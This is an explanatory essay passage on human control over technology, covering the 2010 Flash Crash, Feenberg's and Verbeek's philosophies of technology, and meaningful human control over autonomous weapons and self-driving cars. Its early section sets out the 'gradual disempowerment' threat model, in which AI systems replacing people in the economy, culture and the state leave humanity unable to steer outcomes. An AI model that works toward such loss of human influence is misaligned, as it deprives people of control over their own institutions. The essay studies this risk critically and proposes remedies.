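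*The Flash Crash*, a set of slides, counts 15,422 traders in the E-Mini contract that day, only 16 of them high-frequency. The large seller could have switched off its program, which might have helped a good deal, but it could not have made anyone buy. A high-frequency firm could have stopped trading, but the market would then have had one fewer buyer. Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement as a CFTC commissioner, that "there was no one culprit".

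Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry. Rob Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, denied that the problem was systemic and blamed one badly timed trade by someone who did not know how few buyers there were. Even if Daly is right, the seller did not control the price. Without knowing how many buyers there were, the seller could not predict how a large sale would affect the price, and presumably did not want to sell as prices collapsed.

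The fall stopped when the exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. In its preliminary slides, the SEC (2010) dated the start of the recovery to this pause. Buyers still had to return, so the pause may not fully explain the recovery. But people at the exchange had set up the safeguard in advance, which gave them some control over a market that moved too fast for its traders.

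### Gradual disempowerment

The exchange could pause trading because every E-Mini trader depended on its systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a much larger loss of control for which no such switch exists. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system rebels and each one does what its operators ask. Their argument has six steps:

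1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, and partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent.
3. If AI replaces people in these roles, this dependence will weaken, and so will people's ability to steer.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
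5. The losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to secure what they need to survive.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and workers receive around 60 percent of GDP as pay. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

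Governments have likewise needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats a reason not to antagonise them too much. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an autonomous weapon under the government's control might not refuse. In culture, beliefs have spread only through people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another could remove that limit. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

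The best evidence for the second step comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can become more independent of their citizens, and can use their wealth to keep elites and the military loyal. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found any. Institutions that developed while states needed their citizens may therefore outlast that need, at least for a time. No government has ever been able to do entirely without its people's work, so we cannot tell from history how long such institutions would last if one could.

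The third step relies partly on competitive pressure to replace people. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a skill if they think AI will master it first.

The fifth step is that the obvious remedies might fail. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax the companies that profit and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labour, so they would have less economic leverage over it and it would have more over them. Letting the state regulate AI-made propaganda would also give it more power over what citizens read. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying against limits.

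People in such a world might stay rich but have less and less say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They distinguish this from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because, for example, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. They compare people in the worst cases to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems the cattle neither understand nor influence.

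The argument does not depend on any AI system being in charge of the whole. An AI system that pursues a goal can control some things in the same sense as a thermostat, and a highly capable one could control much more. But thousands of systems working for rival companies could shape the future without any of them controlling it, just as thousands of traders moved the price on May 6 without any of them controlling it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that no single agent or event causes.

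### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario remains largely technological determinism. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. They may even react to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise change what people do long before AI has the effects they fear. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological threshold a "social singularity".

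This is a useful correction, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answered "not necessarily". Strikers lose their leverage when AI can replace them, and a government with enough surveillance could stop protests before they start. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since people can prevent the outcome more easily while strikes and votes still work.

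Recent events give some support to both sides. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 were responding to a danger they foresaw, as Jedlička would expect. President Trump then rejected a slowdown because he wanted to win the race, which is the kind of pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that social conflict makes more futures possible, and some of these could be worse.

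A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Gradual disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more detail on the empirical claims. This criticism seems right, because Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much less institutions must depend on people before they stop serving people. They list the possible tipping points among the questions for future research.

Kulveit has also complained about how people react to the argument. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he describes a researcher who accepts that AI could make people less important to the economy but avoids the implications for states and culture, turning instead to details such as whether machines will outcompete human masseurs. His criticism is fair in the case of massage, which could hardly employ most of the population. But the third step depends on how much human work will stay valuable. If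 people remain essential in many occupations, institutions will go on needing them.

### Restoring control

Xcel's customers know whom to complain to. Xcel could explain the lock prominently when people enrol, set a maximum indoor temperature, or let customers override the lock if they give up that year's $25. In *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress*, Evan Arnet (2026) contrasts outside restraints on power, such as regulation and consumer protection law, with the discretion of whoever holds that power. An enforceable right to override would protect customers better than Xcel's usual practice of allowing overrides, because Xcel stopped allowing them on the first day they became inconvenient.

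Changing the market's rules would do more to prevent another flash crash than finding a culprit, because the next large seller could make the same mistake. Regulators concentrated on the rules. In May 2010 the chair of the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. These pauses would let exchanges stop a fall before it got much worse. Daly mentions another proposal, a consolidated audit trail, which would record trading across the markets and help regulators see what had happened.

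People have nobody to petition about gradual disempowerment as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major decisions that companies leave mainly to AI. They also propose taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own or decide, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because each one means giving up something valuable. Companies and countries will be tempted to evade them, and those that comply may fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

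A remedy for one kind of lost control can make another kind worse. Arnet mentions breaking up large corporations to keep them from having too much power. This makes sense when one company has too much control, but if competition is pushing every company to hand its decisions to AI, more competitors could speed this up. An authority strong enough to restrain every company and government might stop the process, but people would then need a way to override that authority.

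## Whether resistance is the right idea of freedom

In *Resistance Is Futile* (2013), the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that people cannot stand far enough apart from their technologies for "resistance" to describe what they should be doing. Although he doesn't claim that machines have won, he rejects the natural idea that people are free to the extent that they can push back against a technology, or whoever runs it, through overrides, strikes and regulations. The paper is about the work of Andrew Feenberg, whose histories of steam boilers and Minitel show ordinary people contesting technical designs and winning.

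### How interests get into a design

Feenberg wrote his doctorate under Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Marxist-influenced Frankfurt School, and took part in the uprising of students and workers in Paris in May 1968. Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Technical politics*, describes a lasting belief among participants, including Feenberg, that wealthy capitalist societies can still change radically. But Feenberg has never wanted to do away with modern technology. In *Transforming Technology* (2002) he argued that it is no more neutral than a medieval cathedral, because it embodies the values of one industrial civilisation, especially its elites, and that a different civilisation could build different values into it.

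Feenberg's account of how this happens, in *Critical Constructivism*, begins with managers, who can usually decide how a company will do its work without answering to the workers and neighbours who live with the results. He calls this freedom operational autonomy, and argues that managers use it to choose designs that preserve it. Suppose a factory can buy either a machine that any new recruit can run or one that needs an experienced operator, and both make the same parts at the same cost. The first machine makes it easier to replace an operator who complains, so a manager has a reason to prefer it. She need not be greedy or dislike her workers, and her engineers can defend the purchase on technical grounds. If most factories choose as she does, the machine for unskilled workers becomes standard, and engineers learn to design others like it.

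Such a standard is a technical code, like the one for boiler walls. The boiler code protected the public, but a code can also leave people out. Cities long built pavements with a step at every crossing and treated getting around as the wheelchair user's own problem. Disabled people campaigned, legislatures passed accessibility laws, and ramps became part of the specification.

Builders now install ramps without thinking about the campaign for them. Feenberg argues that this distorts the record of public involvement in technology, because people forget successful protests once the demands become standard specifications, while the anti-vaccination movement stays in the news. He is probably right that the record makes public involvement look worse than it is, though nobody has counted the forgotten successes.

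One objection to Feenberg's account is that modern machinery may require bosses, since Soviet factories had no capitalist owners but still had much the same machinery and bosses as Western ones. Feenberg replies that the Soviets brought in the hierarchy when they adopted Western machines and management methods. This reply is plausible but hard to test, since no large economy has developed its machinery from the start under workers' control.

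Feenberg calls the remedy democratic rationalization. The German sociologist Max Weber used "rationalization" for the spread of calculation and technical discipline through modern life, which he associated with bureaucracy. Feenberg's phrase means that people whose interests were left out of a design can force experts to change it, and that the new design can be just as technically sound.

Feenberg gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist helping them tested it and found lead. The scientist's test treated lead as an element with a particular atomic weight, while the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. The residents could show that the problem mattered but needed an expert to identify it, and Feenberg thinks most successful interventions combine lay and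 expert knowledge like this. They also usually come after a technology is in use, often after someone has been harmed.

### Tactics that win and tactics that last

Part of this account comes from the French scholar Michel de Certeau, who distinguished strategies from tactics in *The Practice of Everyday Life*. A strategy belongs to an institution, such as a company or a city government, that has its own base from which to survey a situation and plan. A tactic belongs to people who have no such base and must make do in a space that somebody else controls. Pedestrians use a tactic when they cut across the grass in a park instead of following the paths that planners laid out. In one of de Certeau's examples, a cabinetmaker borrows his employer's lathe to make furniture for his own living room.

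In Feenberg's terms, operational autonomy gives managers a strategic position, and workers and users act tactically within it. But de Certeau thought that people who act tactically cannot keep what they win. A shortcut that pedestrians wear across a park's grass lasts only until the planners fence it off. Feenberg hopes for something more durable, as when the planners notice the worn grass and pave it.

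Planners may also benefit from paving the grass. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022) argues that strategists usually have the means to absorb tactics. Its examples are Minitel, where the telephone company profited from the chatter, and Facebook, which answered its critics in 2014 by offering users fifty gender options. This improved Facebook's relations with LGBT people and also gave it more data about them.

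Whether the users won depends on what they wanted. Someone who wanted her profile to describe her accurately succeeded, and Facebook's benefit doesn't diminish hers. But a user who wanted Facebook to know less about her ended up worse off. Neither gained any say over what Facebook would do with the information, so its operational autonomy was unchanged.

### Why Verbeek rejects the struggle

Verbeek thinks Feenberg's model of oppression and liberation assumes that people already know what they want and that power acts on them from outside. According to the abstract of *Resistance Is Futile*, power relations should instead be understood as the networks in which people become who they are. This objection is more fundamental than the worry that users' victories are small.

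This idea comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he discussed the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed around a central tower. Guards in the tower could see every prisoner, but no prisoner could tell whether a guard was watching. A prisoner who might be watched at any moment learns to supervise himself. Power therefore not only stops him from acting on his wishes but also changes his habits and eventually the wishes themselves. Foucault thought that schools, hospitals and factories shaped people in similar ways. In his late work, on which Verbeek relies most, he asked how people can still shape themselves within these relations of power.

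Verbeek's theory of technological mediation applies this to devices. It holds that technologies shape the perceptions, choices and actions of the people who use them. His best example is obstetric ultrasound. *Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) argues that a scan, besides producing a picture of the fetus, helps to determine what the unborn child is for its parents and what they are in relation to it.

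For example, a scan can measure the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck, and an unusually large amount raises the estimated chance of Down's syndrome. Parents who get this result have to decide whether to have a further test, which may carry a small risk of miscarriage, and perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. The scan has made them responsible for a decision they would not otherwise have faced.

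A couple can refuse the scan, but they will then have chosen not to know something their grandparents could not have known, and other people may hold them responsible for that choice. The scan has changed what refusing means, but it doesn't control what couples do, since two couples with the same result may decide differently.

Verbeek concludes that being "against" technology makes as little sense as being against gravity or language. The comparison works for technology as a whole, because human life would be unrecognisable without any tools. It doesn't work for a particular technology, which people can reject just as they can stop using an insulting word without giving up language. People who resist usually have a particular technology in mind. Verbeek makes a similar distinction in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, where he sets aside the influence of technology in general because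 designers only design particular technologies.

Resistance also does not require a self that technology has never touched. The Italians who voted against nuclear power had grown up with electric light and had probably learned about Chernobyl from television. Technology had shaped how they judged nuclear power, but they still voted to do without it. Foucault did not draw Verbeek's conclusion. He wrote that where there is power there is resistance, and that resistance is never outside power. His argument counts against the belief that resisting will reveal a pure, original self, but it is compatible with people being free to refuse.

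### Accompanying a technology

Verbeek compares the usual ethicist to a border guard who decides which technologies to let in. He wants to replace this role with accompaniment, a term he takes from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. Someone who accompanies a technology gets involved in its design and use, and asks where its effects on people come from and whether they could be different. Verbeek calls the aim "governing" technology and distinguishes it sharply from steering or controlling it.

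In *Designing the Public Sphere*, Verbeek (2015) applies this idea to Google Glass. He worried that wearers could identify a stranger by face and read about her online without her knowing. Users could make a custom of taking the glasses off during conversations, as many people learned not to answer their phones while talking to someone. Designers could add a warning light that comes on with the face recognition, or make the recognition work only after two people have made eye contact for more than five seconds. Google could let people decide what others see when they look them up. Verbeek argues that policymakers should concentrate on how society takes up the device, because asking only whether to permit it would neglect the quality of its effects.

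These proposals are much more useful to an engineer than a general warning about alienation. They also show that accompaniment can involve refusal, since the five-second rule would forbid secretly identifying people in passing. But customs bind only the people who follow them, and the light depends on Google's willingness to install it. Verbeek mentions in a parenthesis that Google might "be obliged" to give people control of their profiles. Most of the political difficulty is in obliging Google to do this, because somebody would have to pass a law that the company might oppose.

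Verbeek says there can be grounds to reject a technology outright. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011) he also makes an exception for complete domination, where a technology leaves people no room to develop their own relation to it. So accompaniment allows for rejecting a technology in principle. In practice, he discourages policymakers from making permission their main question, and he says much less about when they should refuse a technology than about how to improve the ones they accept. *Designing the Public Sphere* assumes that technological development will continue. That is very likely true of technology in general, but a particular product can still fail to catch on with the public, as Google Glass did.

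Being able to refuse also helps people who would rather negotiate. Suppose a company wants to install cameras that detect suspicious behaviour in a city's railway stations. If the company knows the council will accept the cameras in the end, it can reject any condition that would cost it money. If the council may well refuse, the company has a reason to offer to store recordings for less time or accept an independent inspector. A council that rules out refusing therefore loses much of its influence over how the cameras will work.

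*Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* more broadly accuses the ethics of technology of making innovations acceptable instead of asking why a society should have them. It compares this to debating the rules of a violent sport without asking whether anyone should play it. The charge is too harsh on Verbeek, who allows for rejecting a technology, but he does neglect the question of why a society should have it.

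### Which public, and which demands

Feenberg can explain why people should be able to reject or redesign a technology, but he has more trouble saying which of their interventions count as democratic. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* agrees that he has shown technical designs to contain contestable values, but argues that he lacks the ethical resources to justify fully democratizing all technical decisions on that basis. His argument does have this gap, since a design can be open to choice without everyone needing a say in it. Physics doesn't determine the shape of a scalpel, for example, but most patients are happy to leave it to surgeons.

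AIDS patients demanded access to experimental treatments, and Feenberg counts their success as a victory for users. In 2020 many people demanded hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid-19, and large trials soon found that it did not help patients in hospital. A chapter in Darryl Cressman's edited collection on Feenberg's philosophy discusses this case under the heading of "distorted democratization". Both campaigns came from outside the medical establishment and challenged its judgement about a drug, so a definition that looks only at who is protesting cannot tell them apart.

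Feenberg answers that the public need not defer to experts, but that its challenges must uncover real problems that can be solved. This test gives him grounds to reject the anti-vaccination movement, which he regards as dangerous. It is less decisive about hydroxychloroquine, because the lack of a treatment was a real problem and people were wrong only about the solution. Trials were needed to show that, so the test depends on the experts whom the public is challenging. He can accept this, since he thinks redesign requires experts and the public to work together.

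His test also measures whether a demand is sensible, which is different from whether it is democratic. He concedes that democratic publics have made bad decisions about technology, but replies that experience still favours democracy over dictatorship. That is a good answer to the fear that the public will choose badly, but it doesn't say who belongs to the public. If the residents of a street vote against ramps because they dislike how ramps look, they have taken part in designing the street and have also kept wheelchair users off it. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* warns that groups who were once excluded may exclude others in turn. Feenberg could say that the vote was undemocratic because it ignored people whom the decision affected. He would then need to explain how much weight each affected group should have, and his theory offers little help with that.

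### How far the two still disagree

In a reply to Verbeek's paper, Feenberg conceded that his language of the dominating and the dominated had been misleading, and agreed that technologies help form the people who use them. On his account, the struggle was always between social groups that want different things from a technology, not between humanity and technology. This answers much of Verbeek's criticism, because two groups can fight over the design of a hospital even if hospitals have shaped both.

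Feenberg has also argued that conflict over technology need not end with a winner and a loser. Designers can sometimes combine demands that seemed opposed, as in the electric car, which gives environmentalists and commuters much of what they want. But he insists that experts may start listening only under political pressure. He also says that appealing to designers' ethics is not enough, because companies set their engineers' goals. An engineer at Google might have agreed with Verbeek about the warning light and still needed her manager's permission to add it.

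Verbeek has also changed his position slightly. His essay *Politics of Things* (2012) acknowledged that the political role of objects does not come from democratic decisions. In *The Struggle for Technology* (2015) he replied to the philosopher Pieter Lemmens, who had urged people to adopt digital technologies as weapons against an increasingly totalitarian capitalism. Verbeek objected that this again separates people from technologies that have become part of how they live, and pointed out that social media had also helped protesters to organise. But he praised Feenberg's theory as sophisticated and credited him with seeing that technologies help to constitute human beings.

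Several philosophers have since tried to combine the two approaches. Gertz (2020), in *Democratic Potentialities and Toxic Actualities*, argues that Feenberg helps us see a technology's political potential, but that we also need postphenomenology to understand its present political reality. Postphenomenology, the field to which Verbeek's work belongs, studies how particular technologies shape experience. *Discovering subjectivity in the technosystem* (2020) proposes combining Verbeek's attention to the kinds of people that technologies produce with Feenberg's attention to how experts design those technologies, to help us judge what ought to change.

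This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need to choose. Someone may know how prenatal screening changes parents and who decided what it should look for, and still be unsure whether hospitals should offer it to everyone. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who treats continuing disagreement as a normal part of democracy. On that view, everyone may seem to accept a screening policy only because its opponents have no way to be heard.

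### Control by people whom technology has shaped

Verbeek says that governing technology means giving up the idea that we can control it. He is right if control means directing technology from a standpoint it has not influenced. But control in the ordinary sense requires only enough influence to keep things the way one prefers, wherever the preferences came from. Someone who loves music because she grew up with a radio in the kitchen still controls the radio when she changes the station.

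Shaping threatens control when it keeps people from noticing what a technology is doing, or from changing it once they notice. Verbeek describes a classification by the design researcher Nynke Tromp, which sorts a technology's influence on behaviour by whether it is strong or weak and visible or hidden. A speed bump's influence is strong and visible. Drivers can't ignore it, but they know it is there and can ask the council to remove it. A building deliberately designed without a lift has a strong but hidden influence, because people may climb the stairs for years without realising that someone wanted them to. Making such an influence visible does not weaken it, but it allows people to object.

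Parents who learn before a prenatal scan what it may reveal can decide which results they want to hear. Parents who expect only a first picture of their baby may face a decision they never agreed to make. The technology shapes both sets of parents, but those who were informed have more control over how it does so.

Under Verbeek's approach, a couple would think about this before the appointment and decide together what they would do with the results. Under Feenberg's, they would ask who made the neck measurement a routine part of the scan and whether anyone consulted people with Down's syndrome, then join others in pressing the health service to change its rules. A couple whose appointment is next week has time only for Verbeek's approach. But if every couple stops there, the health service will keep offering the scan on the same terms.

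## What it means to control an autonomous system

People who use an autonomous system often have to control it in advance, because once it is running it may act before anyone can correct it. Campaigners and diplomats first asked what such control requires for weapons. People now also use their phrase, "meaningful human control", when discussing cars, hospitals and hiring.

### A phrase from the debate about weapons

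An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In March 2012, Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British government policy, it based the ban on a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Later that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked diplomats at what point human control stops being meaningful.

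The British government already maintained that people would always control its weapons. Article 36 (2015) replied that control had to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 expanded on this in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for a UN meeting in 2016. They suggested that people have more control over a technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if they have accurate information about it and its surroundings, if someone can act in time, and if somebody is accountable for the results.

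Roff and Moyes admitted that the word "meaningful" mainly showed that the concept needed more definition. This vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, since governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it required. But the phrase is little help to engineers designing a system.

### The responsibility gap

In 2016 a driver died when his car, which was driving itself, mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. It is hard to say who should be held responsible for a death like this. The driver did not steer into the truck, the engineers did not intend the car to do so, and there is no point in blaming the car. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that somebody ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites a 2004 paper by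 Andreas Matthias on machines that learn as a source of the idea.

A bank may wrongly refuse a loan because each of its employees sees only part of the process, but someone there could still discover the rule for scoring applicants by reading the program. Learning makes the problem worse, because a system that learns from examples may follow rules that its programmers never wrote and cannot state.

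Somebody can usually be made to pay compensation for harm. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer may owe it even if nobody who worked there did anything wrong. But criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could name a person to take the blame, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that this would be unfair to someone who had no real control, and that courts might not convict. Meaningful human control is supposed to close this responsibility gap by making sure, before any harm happens, that somebody really is in control and can fairly be held responsible.

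### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosophy of free will to work out what meaningful human control requires. They chose a compatibilist theory, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. If responsibility instead depended on a power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might seem to automatically end human responsibility for it.

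The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. One requirement is that the process leading a person to act responds to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of situations she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and then do so. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone lying hurt in the street and recognise a strong reason to help, but still be unable to leave the house.

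The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her choices affect the world, accept that other people may praise or blame her for them, and believe both on good evidence. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons very well, but the process isn't her own because the reasons are another person's.

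Fischer and Ravizza described a process inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They turn the requirement to respond to reasons into a condition called tracking, and the requirement of ownership into one called tracing. The comparison is useful, but its obvious weakness is that a mind belongs to one person, while hundreds of people may help to make and run a machine and may want different things from it.

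### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to separate knowledge from beliefs that merely happen to be true. A device that looks for children near a military target, for example, tracks their presence only if two things hold:

- If children were there, the device would report them.
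- If no children were there, it would not.

Being right so far is therefore not enough for a system to be under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers by tracking the snow behind most of the wolves rather than the animals themselves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

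The system must also respond to human reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the weapon has to abort it too. No device does this perfectly, so people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. How much is enough also depends on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always reads 10 percent too high is good enough for a crew who know about the error, but a new crew who don't know may run out of fuel.

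The tracing condition is that a system's action can be traced to at least one person who helps to design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Philosophers often explain tracing with a drunk driver. He may be incapable of driving properly when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

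The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. A weapon's programmers may know its limits exactly but leave commanders to decide when to use it. The commanders may accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. In that case, nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap.

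Official procedures cannot guarantee that anybody will have both. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A rule requiring the general to assess all this would not ensure that she was able to.

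Meeting the two conditions also does not guarantee that people will use a system well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions, because it does what she wants and she is clearly guilty.

They are right about her guilt, but the example shows that "relevant reasons" is ambiguous. The same weapon would fail the tracking condition if its commander wanted to obey the law. If the relevant reasons are those of whoever uses the weapon, tracking means little more than doing what that person wants. If they are the reasons that ought to count, the war criminal's weapon doesn't track them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must settle case by case whose reasons are relevant.

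### A stop button and an empty control room

In a hypothetical example, an automatic train carries passengers between airport terminals. An attendant in the control room has a stop button and is told to press it when a red light comes on. The light detects only motor faults, so if a door closes on a passenger's coat, the light stays off and the train leaves. The attendant could stop the train at any time, but neither she nor the train responds to the relevant fact, that the coat is caught, so the tracking condition fails. She also doesn't know that the light detects only motor faults, and she thinks safety is the engineers' job. If the engineers think it is hers, the tracing condition fails as well.

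Suppose the airport then installs doors that detect even a thin strap, prevents the train from leaving while anything is caught, and puts walls along the track. An engineer tests the train, learns what the doors can still miss, and accepts that she will have to answer for an accident. The train would now meet both conditions even if the control room were empty. It behaves as people want because of decisions they made months earlier. A stop button might still be a sensible backup, but the airport's control no longer depends on it.

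Experts on autonomous weapons disagree about whether control can work like this in war. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, holds that a person must decide to begin each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets can keep control without an operator at the moment of attack, because they will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the action in space or time. But they doubt that current procedures are enough and think today's weapons could not track the law's requirements on an unpredictable battlefield. Unlike an airport railway, which can be walled off, a weapon faces enemies who will try to create situations that nobody tested.

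### One car and the people behind it

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver must stay alert and take over when the car signals him to, but the car does not check whether he is paying attention. Its manufacturer's advertising also emphasises how much it can do alone.

Suppose this car learned to recognise pedestrians mainly from people on marked crossings. A man then pushes a bicycle across the road between two crossings. The car fails to recognise him as a person and sounds an alarm one second before hitting him. It fails the tracking condition in the same way as the program that looked for snow. Whether it also fails the tracing condition depends on what each person involved in its design and use understood.

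The designer knew that the car had encountered few pedestrians away from crossings. But she assumed that an attentive driver would deal with anything the car failed to detect, so she did not consider herself responsible for its mistakes.

A manager at the manufacturer approved the advertising and decided against a camera to watch the driver's eyes. He knew that customers would hold him responsible for the car's safety, but he had never asked where it was likely to fail. The manufacturer as a whole had all the relevant information, but that does not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires an individual who understands.

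The regulator's official approved the car after it passed her tests, which all took place at crossings. She accepted responsibility for the tests and relied on the manufacturer for everything else.

The driver knew he was legally responsible, and he had a brake pedal, but he had only one second to use it. The car had taken him home two hundred times without a mistake, and nobody had told him that it had difficulty with pedestrians away from crossings.

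None of them both understood the danger and saw it as their own responsibility, so the tracing condition fails too. The driver may well get most of the blame because he was closest to the accident.

Yet all four could have helped to prevent it. The designer could have restricted the system to motorways, where pedestrians are rare. The manager could have paid for the camera and changed the advertising. The official could have tested the car between crossings, or refused to approve it for city streets. The driver could have switched the system off in town if someone had warned him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can also meet the tracking condition by changing a machine's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. The same software might then respond to everything it needed to.

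This strengthens the case that people still shape technology as designers, co-designers and users. Even if nobody can intervene effectively once a system is running, several people can control beforehand what it will do. But this kind of control works best for situations that somebody foresaw, and it gives some people much more control than others. The driver could only choose where to use the car, and the man with the bicycle had no say.

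### Whose reasons should the car track?

Suppose the manufacturer fixes the fault, and the car now stops for anyone in the road. It still has to choose a speed on a residential street. The driver is late and wants to exceed the limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Parents who live there want cars to drive at 30. A car that drives at exactly 50 tracks the reasons of the authority that set the limit, but not those of the driver or the parents.

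Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but need not adopt an individual driver's own interpretation of them. This seems right when the driver is merely late, but it is harder to accept when a parent is taking an injured child to hospital, because many people would consider that a good reason to speed on an empty road. Under this rule, the parent's only recourse would be to get the speed limit changed.

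Two people can agree that the car must track the relevant reasons and still disagree about whether it does. Feenberg's theory of democratic technology has a similar difficulty, since it does not specify how much weight each affected group should have. Under the tracking condition, somebody still has to choose whose reasons the car will follow, but the disagreement is easier to see, and a designer who has to write that choice down can't easily pretend it is purely technical.

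### From conditions to designs

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include van den Hoven, propose four properties that would help engineers meet the two conditions. They illustrate these properties with the car and an AI system that scores job applicants' video interviews.

- An explicit moral domain. Engineers already specify the conditions, such as types of road, in which a car can drive itself. A "moral operational design domain" also specifies where it ought to. A car might be able to drive past a school as the children come out, for example, but people might reasonably decide that a human should do it.
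- Compatible representations. The people and the machine need compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits. If the driver believes the car is in charge and the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is steering.
- Ability and authority that match responsibility. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. An employer who approves every recommendation from the interview system without examining it has authority but has not used the ability that should go with it.
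- Links between the machine's actions and human decisions. People who make morally important decisions about a system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. After an accident, investigators should be able to work back from what the machine did to the decisions that led to it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement for links is stricter than the original tracing condition. A company may have a responsible designer, but outsiders cannot confirm this if nobody recorded who decided what.

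Matching responsibility to ability may be the most useful of the four, because engineers can check it before anyone gets hurt. They can measure how long drivers need to take over and compare that with how much warning the car gives. If drivers need several seconds and get only one, the manufacturer should either have the car warn them earlier or stop holding them responsible for what happens next.

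Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the properties by brainstorming across several disciplines, not by testing whether systems with them cause less harm. The properties make a reasonable checklist, though the moral domain will be hard to define. The researchers accept that its boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morality. They want humans to decide when a system may leave its domain and whether to use AI at all.

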